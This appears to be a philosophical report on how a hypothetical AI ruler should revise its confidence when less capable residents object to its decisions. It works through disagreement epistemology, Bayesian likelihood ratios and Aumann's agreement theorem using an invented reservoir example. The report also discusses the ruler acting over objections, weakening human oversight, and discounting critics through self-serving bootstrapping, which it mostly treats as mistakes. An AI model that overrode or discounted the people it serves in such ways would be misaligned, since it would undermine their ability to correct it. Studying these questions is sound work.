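# When an AI ruler should change its mind because less capable people keep objecting

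## An AI ruler, its objectors and the terms of the question

The epistemology of disagreement studies what a person should believe after learning that someone else has reached a different answer to the same question. Most work in the field concerns disagreement between equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) treats an example by the philosopher David Christensen as the central case. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen holds that, because the friends have been equally good at such sums in the past, each should come to think the two figures about equally likely.

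An artificial intelligence (AI) that governed people would have two advantages in a dispute with them. It would reason better than they do, and it could act over their objections. In this report, "the ruler" means such an AI, and an "objector" is a person who rejects one of its decisions. If some people still object after the ruler has given its full reasons for a decision and answered the replies, how much should their objections lower its confidence that it decided well? And how could it tell whether an objection reveals its own mistake or only the objector's limits?

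Such a ruler is hypothetical, but political theorists have begun to analyse the case. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. John Rawls required that citizens be able to understand the reasons behind political power. Joseph Raz allowed people to follow an authority whose reasoning they could not understand, provided they could judge its track record. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements from this tradition and from AI safety research, and finds structural failures on four. Safeguards that work separately under human rulers also start to fail together, because they all rely on the ability of the governed to oversee the ruler. If Rost is right, people will often miss the ruler's mistakes, so much depends on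 how the ruler responds to the objections they do raise.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the beliefs of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be more likely to be true than human beliefs, and that humans should therefore defer to it whenever feasible. He called this the principle of epistemic deference. It applies only to humans and leaves open what the superintelligence should conclude when they do not defer.

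One might suppose that such people simply reason badly. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives grounds for doubting it. He examines the view that a user should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a reliable AI. The argument for that view starts from track records: if the AI reliably outperforms you, any half-measure, such as weighing its verdict against your own, risks making you less accurate. Lange rejects the conclusion. He would have users count the AI's verdict as one strong reason among others, and withhold deference when

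- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI,
- the AI shows systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or
- the user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange addresses users and does not discuss what an AI should conclude from their dissent. Still, a person in any of these four situations could reasonably object to a ruler that she rightly thinks more reliable than herself. Lange also warns that people impressed by an AI's success may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Such people will probably keep quiet, so a ruler cannot safely take silence as agreement either.

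### The reservoir

The running example in this report is invented, including its numbers. An AI governs a region that includes a town of 10,000 residents, who get their water from wells. The AI is 95% confident that moving the town to a reservoir would be better for them. It explains the plan fully, including the measurements, forecasts, costs and alternatives and why it rejected those alternatives, and it answers the replies. Some residents still object.

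One quick answer is that the ruler may ignore the residents because it is right more often than they are. The *Symposium Introduction* on Syndicate, an online venue for scholarly discussion, gives a general form of this answer. When one party is better placed than another, belief should follow the better-placed party's view, and that party has a reason to stay steadfast. The opposite quick answer is that the ruler must heed the residents because it can err, as everyone can.

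The problem with the argument that the ruler is right more often is that it relies on an average. Suppose the ruler has made 1,000 decisions and got 950 right, and people kept objecting to 100 of the 1,000 after hearing the full explanation. The ruler could easily have been right on only 70 of those 100. The reservoir is one of the decisions people kept rejecting. The ruler would still be more likely to be right about it than its objectors, but it should be about 70% confident instead of 95%.

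The appeal to fallibility fails for a different reason. A ruler that is 95% confident has already allowed a 5% chance that it is wrong, so reminding it that everyone errs adds nothing new. The reminder also doesn't specify how much weight objections should get. In a town of 10,000, somebody will object to almost any plan, and a ruler that abandoned every plan somebody objected to could hardly govern. Martin (2019) argues in *What Is the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement?* that philosophers have been wrong to find significance only in disagreement with equals. But the basic significance he finds in every disagreement is that the opposing party is wrong, which is not by itself a reason to heed that party.

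### Credence, standing and evidence about one's own reasoning

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that probabilities can represent credences, and that we can assess how rational credences are by seeing whether they follow certain rules (Metcalf 2022, *Bayesianism*). A resident with a credence of 0.6 that the reservoir is better disagrees with a ruler at 0.95, although both think it more likely than not.

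An epistemic superior is someone better placed than you, through evidence or ability, to get a given question right. An inferior is worse placed, and a peer is equally well placed. These terms are relative to the question, so the ruler may be every resident's superior on the geology of the aquifer but know less than one of them about how her own well behaves in August.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of measuring someone's standing as a judge of a question. Suppose I am very confident that the planet is warming, and I think Taylor is as likely as I am to judge the matter correctly. Before I hear her view, she is my peer. But I might also think that if she denied the planet was warming, there would be a 95% chance that I was the one who was right. She is then my peer in general but my inferior if we disagree. Two students, Janice and Danny, are peers in both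 senses, because they know from years of homework that when their answers differ, each is right 40% of the time and neither is right the other 20%. Their estimate rests on a track record, whereas my 95% comes mainly from my confidence in the claim Taylor would be denying. A ruler could discount every objector in the same way, because of its confidence in its own claims, and philosophers disagree about whether it may.

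Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has reasoned, rather than about the question itself. For example, a crack in the dam is evidence about whether the reservoir is a good idea, while a fault in the program that produced the ruler's forecasts is evidence about how far the ruler should trust its own thinking about the reservoir. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kelly (2006) argues that when a competent peer believes something because of a body of evidence, that is a reason to think the evidence supports the belief. It is no further reason to think the belief true, because the peer's opinion rests on evidence already considered, and counting both would count that evidence twice. On this view, a resident who objects after reading everything the ruler published, and has no other evidence, gives the ruler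 no new information about water, and at most some about how well it read its data. Other philosophers reply that an opinion can be evidence for the claim itself, even if people seldom cite it that way.

Conciliatory views hold that learning of a disagreement should move your credence towards the other party's. On the strongest of these views, two peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 should both move to 0.5. Steadfast views hold that you may sometimes keep your credence, even when a peer disagrees. The debate has mainly been about peers, and it isn't obvious what should replace splitting the difference when one party is a much better judge.

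### Bayes' rule in odds form

What the ruler needs is a way to turn an objection into an amount, and probability theory supplies one. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, one multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it:

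new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, your friends Andrew and Betty, a couple, have promised that one of them will collect you from the airport, and you are not sure which. With some invented numbers, say you think Andrew is three times as likely to come, so the odds on Betty are 1 to 3. Then you get a message from their shared phone that the car is running late. If Betty runs late on 60% of such trips and Andrew on 10%, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the odds on Betty become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1. Your credence that she is driving rises from 25% to about 67%. If Andrew also ran late on 60% of trips, the ratio would be 1, and you would learn nothing about the driver from the message.

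When the ruler is 95% confident in a decision, the odds that the decision is wrong are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An objection multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that people would object if the ruler were wrong divided by the probability that they would object if it were right. In the imagined record of 1,000 decisions, 30 of the 50 wrong decisions (60%) met with surviving objections, as did 70 of the 950 right ones (about 7.4%). The likelihood ratio is therefore a little over 8, which raises the odds of error to 30 to 70. The ruler's confidence falls to 70%, the same figure as a direct count gives.

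A ratio of 1 would leave the ruler's confidence at 95%. A ratio below 1, meaning people object more to the ruler's good decisions than to its bad ones, would raise that confidence. So even a sincere, well-informed and loud objection gives the ruler no reason to change its confidence if people would have been just as likely to make it against a sound plan.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one advantage of using likelihood ratios is that people who start with very different credences can still agree on the ratio if they know how often the evidence appears when the claim is true and when it is false. Scientists design experiments so that they know these frequencies. An AI ruler usually would not know how often people object when it is right and when it is wrong, because measuring that requires settling which of its past decisions were right, and the ruler and its objectors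 still dispute many of them.

### What an objection disputes

The claim that the reservoir is "better for the residents" rests on facts, predictions and values, and an objector may dispute any of them. The ruler may say that the wells are contaminated, and she may reply that the samples came from two disused ones. She may doubt that the reservoir will stay full through a run of dry years. Or she may accept every figure in the plan and still think cleaner water is not worth flooding the old cemetery. Kelly opens his paper by asking how much a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb, and whether the decision was morally justified. Two historians could agree entirely on the first question and still disagree completely on the second.

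Suppose the ruler's 95% confidence is the product of three probabilities: 99% that the wells are as bad as it thinks, 98% that the reservoir will then perform as forecast, and 98% that, given both, the gain outweighs what the town loses. If the cemetery objection lowered the last figure to 80%, the total would fall to about 78%, even though the estimates for the wells and the reservoir had not changed. Giving this objector more data on the wells would not address her objection, because she accepts that part of the ruler's case.

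Values raise a further difficulty, because a credence makes sense only where there is something to be right about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits its discussion to disputes that have a fact of the matter, or that the parties can reasonably think have one. Some philosophers would deny that the cemetery question is such a dispute. But whether a plan is better for people depends partly on what they care about, and what they care about is a matter of fact. The ruler cannot simply assume that it knows this better than the resident, who is describing her own attachments. She may describe them badly, or change her mind after ten years of clean water, but her testimony is evidence that the ruler cannot get from geology.

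### Changing one's mind and giving way

Someone can be more or less confident that an action is right, but usually must either take it or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues agree that the choice is too close to call. She should suspend judgement on which is better, but she cannot suspend treatment, because if she goes on investigating for days, she has in effect decided against surgery. The ruler is in the same position, since the town keeps drinking from the wells while the ruler reconsiders.

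Changing one's mind, then, means moving one's credence, and giving way means letting the other party's wishes settle what happens. Either can occur without the other. The ruler might drop from 95% to 80% after the hearings and build the reservoir anyway, because 80% is still good odds. It might also stay at 95% and leave the wells alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, gives a medical example of the second case. A doctor named Betty is very confident that her patient Allan should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. If Allan refuses, we expect her to defer, and not to slip the drug in with his other medicines, even if she is as confident in her judgement as before.

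Knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to command, so Betty's expertise does not entitle her to overrule Allan. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the expert/boss fallacy. Rost applies the point to superintelligent rulers, arguing that making better decisions would not settle whether they may govern. So a ruler can have reasons to give way that have nothing to do with the chance that it is wrong. But giving way can also do great harm. In another example from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an AI that runs a city's electrical grid defers to a single person who wants to shut it down, and many people may suffer or die as a result.

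## How far one objection should lower the ruler's confidence

Suppose one resident still objects to the reservoir, and the ruler does not yet know what the other 9,999 think. The ruler's credence in the plan is 0.95 and hers is 0.2. If the ruler split the difference, its credence would fall to about 0.58, which is an oddly large drop for a good judge to make after hearing from a weaker one. But if the ruler ignored her altogether, it would be assuming that she never notices anything it has missed.

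### Elga's rule and the horse races

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule that covers superiors, peers and inferiors. Before you think a question through, you can estimate how likely you would be to get it right if you and a certain person disagreed about it. Once you do disagree, that probability, given whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement, is how confident you should be that you are right. In one of Elga's examples, your friend, unlike you, cannot think straight in hot weather, and you judge in advance that she has an 80% chance of being the one who is mistaken in any hot-weather disagreement. When you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

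The ruler can apply Elga's "before" even if it first heard of this resident long after studying the aquifer, by asking what it would expect of her and of itself if it set aside its reasoning about the reservoir. The circumstances it considers can include how confident each party was, how much coffee each had drunk, and how absurd each finds the other's answer, but not the detailed argument for the disputed conclusion. If they included that argument, the ruler would have to work through the reservoir question again to apply the rule, and the rule would then only require it to take account of everything it knows.

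Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, follows an argument by the philosopher Carey to illustrate how an actual disagreement changes the odds of being right. You and a colleague, Rory, count the mistakes in the same texts. Out of every 100 texts, you agree and are right on 80, agree and are wrong on 10, and disagree on 10, with each of you right on half of those. Before you hear Rory's count for a text, you have an 85% chance of being right. If you learn that it differs from yours, your chance falls to 50%, because the text is one of the 10 on which you disagree.

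Elga defends his rule with an argument about horse races. You and a friend judge a long series of races without learning which horses won, and at the start you think her as good a judge as you are. Suppose that each time you disagreed, you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would be almost certain that your record was better than hers. You would conclude that you were the better judge simply by comparing your answers with hers and marking most of hers wrong where you disagreed. Elga calls this bootstrapping and finds it absurd, even if you really were the better judge, because the comparison gave you no evidence of it.

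The ruler has good grounds for thinking itself a better judge than the resident, so it need not treat her as a peer. But it cannot get those grounds from disputes whose outcome nobody has checked. Suppose later measurements show that it was right in 86% of its past disputes with residents about water. If it counted each new dispute as a 95% likely success because its reasoning seemed that strong, its estimated success rate would rise towards 95% as it overruled more people, even if nobody tested another well. Over decades, the ruler could become very sure of itself in this way.

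### Two likelihoods

Elga leaves open how to judge other people's abilities, and Mulligan shows what such a judgement has to include in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by choosing a general rule, conciliatory or steadfast, and applying it even where it gives the wrong answer. He would treat the other person's opinion as data, like a reading from an instrument, and update on it.

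Let *c* be the ruler's credence that its plan is right before it hears from the resident. Let *f* be the probability that she objects if the plan is right, and *h* the probability that she objects if it is wrong. The chance that the plan is right and she objects is *c* × *f*, and the chance that it is wrong and she objects is (1 − *c*) × *h*. She has objected, so only these two possibilities remain, and the ruler's new credence is the share that belongs to its being right:

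new credence = *c* × *f* ÷ [*c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *h*]

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, rearranged, with *h* ÷ *f* as the likelihood ratio. What the ruler knows about the resident's intelligence, information and bias affects the result only through *h* and *f*.

Equal weight between peers then follows as a special case. You are right about 85 texts in 100, and Rory disagrees with you on 5 of those 85, so *f* is about 6%. You are wrong about the other 15, and Rory disagrees with you on 5 of those, so *h* is about 33%. The ratio of *h* to *f* is about 5.7, and multiplying your 15 to 85 odds of error by it gives even odds.

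The weight of an opinion depends partly on whether the two parties tend to make the same errors, and not only on who is the better judge. Mulligan gives the example of two weather forecasters who rely only on the same radar data. Even if the second is the better forecaster, her opinion adds nothing to the first one's, as long as neither could have misread the data. So a less capable person who would have noticed a fault in the ruler's plan can be a more useful critic than someone more capable who would have repeated it.

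An objection should also lower the ruler's confidence less if the ruler expected it. Mulligan imagines being 80% confident that a tax rise on the rich is just, and having a conservative colleague who will almost certainly call it unjust. When the colleague does, Mulligan should hardly change his mind, because he expected it. If the colleague called the tax just, that would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a resident opposes nearly every public work, and would object with probability 0.98 if the reservoir were a mistake and 0.95 if it were not. Her objection would leave the ruler's confidence a little under 95%. If she accepted the plan, the ruler's confidence would rise to about 98%.

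In Mulligan's model, a ruler cannot dismiss an objection just because it predicted that objection. He uses a formula from the statisticians Genest and Schervish, in which the ruler's new credence equals its old one plus a weight times the difference between the opinion reported and the opinion expected. Suppose the ruler's credence in the plan is 0.95 and it expects the resident to report 0.2. If she instead reported almost 1, the formula would add nearly 0.8 times her weight. Credence cannot exceed 1, so her weight can be at most about 0.06. The ruler therefore cannot consistently believe that she has excellent judgement, that she will probably reject the plan, and that the plan is 95% likely to be right. If it respects her judgement, it should have lowered its confidence when it first predicted that she would object.

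### One resident and the reservoir

Now suppose the resident is better at telling wrong plans from right ones. After the full explanation, she would still object with probability 0.6 if the plan were wrong and 0.2 if it were right, a likelihood ratio of 3. Her objection therefore raises the ruler's odds of error from 1:19 to 3:19 and lowers its confidence from 95% to about 86%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 decisions like this one, the ruler would get 50 wrong, and she would object to 30 of those. She would also object to 190 of the 950 it got right. About six out of seven of her 220 objections would therefore be mistaken, but each one would still raise the ruler's estimate of its own chance of error from 5% to nearly 14%.

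If the ruler had started at 99.9%, the same objection would have left it at about 99.7%. The objection triples the odds of error in both cases, but here they started so low that they are still low after tripling.

| Ruler's starting credence | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
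| 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.9985 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

If the ruler is 99.9% confident that its plan is good, even an objection from someone ten times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one would lower its confidence only to about 99%. When a ruler is very confident, whether that confidence was justified matters more than anything about the objector.

### Inferiors who are usually wrong

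A ruler would rarely have exact values for *h* and *f*, so a simpler test would be useful. One classification in the philosophical literature sorts inferiors by how often they are right about a subject:

- Competent inferiors are right more often than not, though less often than the superior. Their disagreement gives the superior some reason to doubt its view.
- Inadequate inferiors do no better than a coin, because they are ignorant or don't care whether what they say is true. Their disagreement is no evidence either way.
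- "Malicious" inferiors are wrong more often than not, usually through prejudice or a false theory and not through ill will. Their disagreement should make the superior more confident, and their agreement should worry it.

Elga accepts something like the last claim. If you think a friend has been wrong often enough about closely related questions, his rule requires you to become more confident when she disagrees.

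The three kinds sometimes correspond to likelihood ratios above 1, equal to 1 and below 1. For example, suppose a resident believes that clear water is safe and cloudy water is dangerous, but in his region the poison is invisible and the cloudiness is harmless chalk. He objects to good plans with probability 0.6 and to bad ones with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so his objection raises the ruler's confidence in a plan from 95% to about 97%.

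But a resident can be wrong more often than right and still have a ratio above 1. Suppose she objects with probability 0.9 if the ruler is wrong and 0.6 if it is right, and suppose again that 95% of the ruler's decisions are right. In 1,000 decisions, she correctly objects to 45 of the 50 bad ones and correctly accepts 380 of the 950 good ones. She is right 425 times and mistaken 575 times, so the classification would put her among the malicious inferiors, and her objection would make the ruler more confident. Yet she is 1.5 times as likely to object to a bad decision as to a good one, so her objection should lower the ruler's confidence from 95% to about 93%.

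The ruler can also make the opposite mistake of losing confidence because a usually accurate resident objects. A resident who objects to 5% of bad decisions and 10% of good ones is right about 86% of the time, and so counts as competent, because she accepts most of the ruler's decisions and most of them are good. But she is half as likely to object to a bad decision as to a good one, a ratio of 0.5, so her objection should make the ruler more confident.

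Suppose a share *r* of the ruler's decisions are right, and a resident objects to a share *h* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones. The resident's rate of being right is then (1 − *r*) × *h* + *r* × (1 − *f*). A simple test of whether the resident's objections deserve weight is whether this rate is more than one half. Another test is whether *h* is larger than *f*. The two tests agree when *r* is one half. When *r* is 0.95, the rate depends almost entirely on how rarely the resident objects, so the better the ruler, the more the simple test favors people who keep quiet. A capable ruler that relied on it would dismiss its most frequent critics, including those who were good at spotting its mistakes.

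The Neo-Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) gave other reasons to listen to inferiors. Ooi argues in *Wang Yangming on ‘Unquestioning Obedience’ and Epistemic Superiority* that Wang encouraged superiors to move towards inferiors' views in some disputes. Wang held that everyone has *liangzhi*, a faculty for telling right from wrong that selfish desires can cloud but never destroy, so the inferior may be right in any dispute. He also held that even the sages made mistakes, and that they were great because they were willing to correct them. He asked his own disciples to point out his faults. Ooi concludes that a superior should give an inferior's disagreement some weight, though not necessarily equal weight.

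In the calculation's terms, Wang gives reasons to think that the ruler's starting odds of error are above zero and that an inferior's ratio can be above 1, but he does not show that any particular inferior's ratio is above 1. His case is stronger for the moral question about the cemetery than for the state of the wells, because *liangzhi* is mainly a moral faculty.

Wang was quicker to discount people he thought selfish, and a ruler could easily misuse that idea. Suppose the reservoir would flood a landowner's farm, and she would object with probability 0.9 whether or not the plan was good for the town. Her objection alone should then not change the ruler's confidence in the plan. But if she also reports a crack in the rock where the dam would stand, the ruler can send someone to look, and her motive has no bearing on whether the crack is there.

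### When the ruler keeps the score

All these calculations use the ruler's own estimates of *h* and *f*, which depend on which past decisions it considers mistakes. If it misjudges those decisions, it may also misjudge how reliable its objectors are.

The resident with a ratio of 3 objected to 30 of the ruler's 50 bad decisions and 190 of its 950 good ones. Suppose the ruler has recognised only 10 of the 50 as mistakes and believes the other 40 were sound. If she objected to 6 of the 10 recognised mistakes, the same 60% as before, then the ruler counts her other 214 objections as objections to good decisions, of which it thinks there were 990. Her ratio is then about 2.8, close to the true 3. But the ruler now thinks it is right 99% of the time, so after she objects it is still about 97% confident in its decision, when it should be 86% confident.

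The result is worse if she mainly catches the mistakes that the ruler overlooks. Suppose she objected to only 2 of the 10 bad decisions that it recognised, but to 28 of the 40 that it missed. By the ruler's count, she objected to 20% of its bad decisions and 22% of its good ones. Her ratio drops to about 0.9, so her objection makes the ruler slightly more confident. The errors it missed are blind spots, which the ruler's own checking tends to miss because it shares the fault that caused them. The ruler counts her correct objections to these errors as mistakes, so she seems to it to be often wrong.

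Christensen's independence principle addresses part of this problem by requiring people to set aside the disputed reasoning when they decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with them. If a resident denies the ruler's claim that the wells are contaminated, the ruler may not use her denial as evidence that she is a poor judge of wells. It may consider her earlier warnings if something other than its disputed reasoning, such as a laboratory test or a dam failure, showed whether they were right. For decisions whose results nobody can check in this way, the ruler would have to admit that it does not know the likelihood ratio well.

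Extreme claims pose a problem for the independence principle. In Justin's retelling of an example from Kelly, Rory's colleague Max, who normally knows as much common history as she does, tells her that the Black Death never happened. Rory would naturally answer that the evidence for the plague is overwhelming. But under the principle she must set that reasoning aside, and without it she seems to have no reason to prefer her own view to Max's.

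Christensen replies that Rory has other reasons to dismiss the denial. When a well-informed person denies something so familiar, he is probably joking, drunk or paying off a bet, and Rory can think so without relying on her evidence about the plague. Elga gives a similar answer for a case in which you calculate that each diner owes $28 and your friend calculates $280. If her answer seems insane to you, that is one of the circumstances of the disagreement, and you probably expected in advance to be right in such circumstances. But if your answer seems just as insane to her, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such past disputes, you should be 50% confident in yours. A ruler that finds an objection absurd should likewise check how often objections it found absurd have proved correct.

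Justin would narrow the independence principle so that people set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in question. Rory cannot appeal to common historical knowledge, because Max is her equal on it. She can appeal to a magazine article about the plague that she has just read, because it goes beyond what they share. Justin admits that it is unclear where common knowledge stops. The narrowed principle also suits peers better than a ruler and its people. A ruler usually has a great deal of evidence that residents lack, and if it could use all of that evidence to dismiss them, the principle would hardly restrain it. The principle would restrain a ruler more once residents had the same evidence, as they do after a full explanation.

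Jennifer Lackey thinks no general principle is possible, and that in each case you weigh how well justified your belief is against how sure you are that the other person is your equal. Justin answers with a case about hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning while people still feel clear-headed. Rory is flying a small plane and calculates that she has enough fuel. Max points out that at this altitude they are at moderate risk of hypoxia, and that hypoxic pilots get such sums right only half the time. Rory cannot dismiss his warning by pointing to how certain her sums make her, because his warning is a reason to doubt those sums. Similarly, if a resident showed that a faulty update might have damaged the ruler's forecasting program, the ruler could not reply that its forecasts were 95% certain.

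### How much weight the ruler's own reasoning deserves

Kelly argues in his 2005 paper that you need not set aside your own reasoning when a peer disagrees. If you have examined the evidence thoroughly, even strong disagreement does not by itself make it irrational to keep your belief. At most one of you has read the evidence correctly, and that person is entitled to keep their belief. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. If it allows a person to keep a belief when a peer disagrees, it should also allow a ruler to keep one when less capable people object.

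Kelly may be right about which party is more rational, but his view does little to help the ruler find out which party that is. A ruler would believe it had read the evidence correctly, and would keep its confidence, whether it was right or had a blind spot.

Kelly later defended a total-evidence view, on which both the original evidence and the fact of disagreement count. Strong original evidence can then outweigh an objection, but the objection still has some weight. Bayes' rule works in much the same way when the ruler starts from its own credence and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. Mulligan suggests that his formulas could serve as a framework for such a view.

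The two approaches can give very different results when the ruler is very confident. Suppose its analysis of the reservoir gives 99.9%, but its past claims of 99.9% on similar questions were right only 95% of the time. If the ruler trusts this analysis, the objection with a ratio of 3 lowers its confidence to 99.7%. If it relies on its record instead, as Elga's rule requires, the objection leaves its confidence at 86%, and the chance of error is about 45 times as large.

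The record seems the better guide in that example. If claims the ruler makes with 99.9% confidence come true only 95% of the time, it should have been less than 99.9% confident even before anyone objected. The ruler has more reason to trust its analysis when it has checked this plan more carefully than the ones in its record, or when the record is short. But it should have some outside evidence that the extra checking helps, or it will again be relying on its own reasoning to judge its reasoning.

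David Enoch defends more self-trust than this. He argues that everyone has to start from their own beliefs, so you may treat a disagreement as some evidence that the other person is a less reliable judge than you. On his view, you should lower your confidence in the claim and in both people's reliability, but lower it more for the other person. Enoch accepts that this permits some bootstrapping, because he thinks that forbidding it leads to scepticism about everything. Justin objects that Enoch uses the same disagreement twice. If you have already counted it as the other person's mistake, it is no longer a reason to doubt yourself, and only the general possibility of error remains. The danger is greater for a ruler than for the private thinkers Enoch has in mind, because a ruler that lowered its confidence in each objector a little more than in itself would eventually give its regular critics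 almost no weight.

Conciliatory views also have problems. Jehle and Fitelson showed that someone who averages credences on some questions but not on related ones can end up with probabilities that do not add up to 1. This is an objection to averaging, which the ruler can avoid by updating on likelihoods instead. Dixon (2024) argues that conciliatory views undermine themselves. Philosophers who are peers disagree about whether peers should conciliate, so the view requires them to suspend judgement about it. Justin replies that this argument treats belief as all or nothing. If one philosopher is confident of the view and another is undecided, averaging still leaves the first fairly confident. The reply is weaker when the other philosopher firmly rejects the view, as many do.

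Justin claims only that conciliatory views probably follow if evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs about the world, and he considers it an open question whether it should. Until that is settled, if the ruler thought the two ways of handling its 99.9% were equally likely to be correct, it could average their results and be about 93% confident in the reservoir after the resident's objection.

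## Why rational parties should not stay in disagreement

In the calculations above, the exchange ended after a resident objected once and the ruler adjusted its confidence. But she could also learn from the ruler's answer, and her next opinion would then be new evidence for the ruler. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if both parties reason perfectly and start from the same assumptions, such an exchange cannot end with them knowingly disagreeing. A ruler whose people still object after a full explanation therefore knows that at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold in its case. If it can work out which one, it will have a much better idea of whether the mistake is its own.

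### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's theorem concerns two Bayesians, called Alice and Bob in Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*. They have a common prior, which means that before either learned anything private, they agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world. Each then learns different things and forms a credence in some claim, *p* for Alice and *q* for Bob. Aumann proved that if *p* and *q* are common knowledge, they must be equal, even if Alice doesn't know what evidence Bob has. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

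The proof relies on a fact about averages. Suppose every pupil in a school belongs to one class and one sports team. If girls make up 30% of every class, they make up 30% of the school. They can't also make up 50% of every team, because then they would make up 50% of the school.

Let the pupils stand for possible states of the world, and the girls for the states in which the claim is true. What Alice has learned narrows the possibilities to one class, and what Bob has learned narrows them to one team. The whole school contains every state that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's credence is common knowledge only if she would have the same credence in every class in the school, because otherwise their common knowledge would leave open a state in which her credence was different. So *p* is the proportion of girls in the whole school, and by the same reasoning so is *q*. Alice and Bob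 have a common prior, so they count the pupils in the same way, and *p* equals *q*.

The proof does not depend on which party knows more. Even if the ruler had a million measurements and the resident knew about only one well, they would reach the same credence if the assumptions held.

### Trading announcements

People seldom start with common knowledge of each other's credences. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two parties with a common prior can reach it by taking turns announcing their credences, each updating on the other's last announcement. If the number of possible states is finite, the announcements eventually become equal and stay equal.

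Suppose a pipe has nine valves in a row and one is leaking, with each equally likely to be the one. The question is whether the leak is at valve 3 or 4, which supply the school. By listening, a resident can tell only whether the leak is in valves 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. From its pressure sensors, the ruler can tell only whether the leak is in valves 1–4, in valves 5–8 or at valve 9. Each knows what the other can detect. The leak is in fact at valve 1.

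| Turn | Speaker | Credence that the leak is at 3 or 4 | What the announcement rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resident | 1/3 | Valves 7–9, where she would have said 0 |
| 2 | Ruler | 1/2 | Valves 5 and 6, where it would have said 0 |
| 3 | Resident | 1/3 | Valve 4, where she would now have said 1 |
| 4 | Ruler | 1/3 | Nothing further |

At turn 3, the resident only repeats her estimate of 1/3, yet the ruler changes its mind. If the leak had been at valve 4, she would have become certain of it from the ruler's estimate of 1/2. Because she stays at 1/3, the ruler can rule out valve 4. It doesn't need to hear what she heard, so an exchange like this can pass on knowledge that she could not put into words.

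The table also shows why Aumann's theorem needs common knowledge. After turn 2, both parties have heard the numbers 1/3 and 1/2 but still disagree. The theorem does not yet apply, because the ruler does not know whether the resident will keep to 1/3 after hearing its 1/2.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two parties with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by making 1/(δε²) announcements. This refuted his initial conjecture that such exchanges might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest, rational people go on disagreeing. If ε and δ are both one quarter, 64 announcements are enough. Aaronson remarks that if any two people could get that close about sea-level rise after an hour's conversation, the world would be a very different place.

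The bound does not depend on how much private knowledge the parties have. As long as they are still likely to be more than ε apart, each announcement probably surprises the listener and changes the listener's credence. Aaronson tracks the average of the squared credence, which can only rise as a party learns more. Each such announcement raises this average by more than δε², and the average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) of them. The parties do not need to announce exact numbers. Each can say whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information. This takes two bits a turn, and the total number of bits is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant.

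But both parties have to speak, because a ruler that only explains, no matter how well, will not learn what the resident knows. Aaronson gives the example of a quantity equal to (2*x* + *y*)/3, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the ruler knows *x*, which counts for more, and the resident knows *y*. If the ruler explains everything it knows and the resident says nothing, she can work out the quantity exactly, but the ruler's estimate is still off by 1/6.

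Aumann's assumptions also imply that someone who has heard your estimate and then tells you hers should expect your next estimate to equal hers on average, a result Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice, who has heard this, tells him that she gives them 90%. If they have a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%, rather than 10% or 15%, though it may be a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows. Now suppose the ruler has taken a resident's objection into account and tells her that it is 86% confident in the reservoir. Under Aumann's assumptions, it should expect her next estimate to average 86%. If it expects 25% instead, it already believes that one of the assumptions is false, and it should ask itself which one before she replies.

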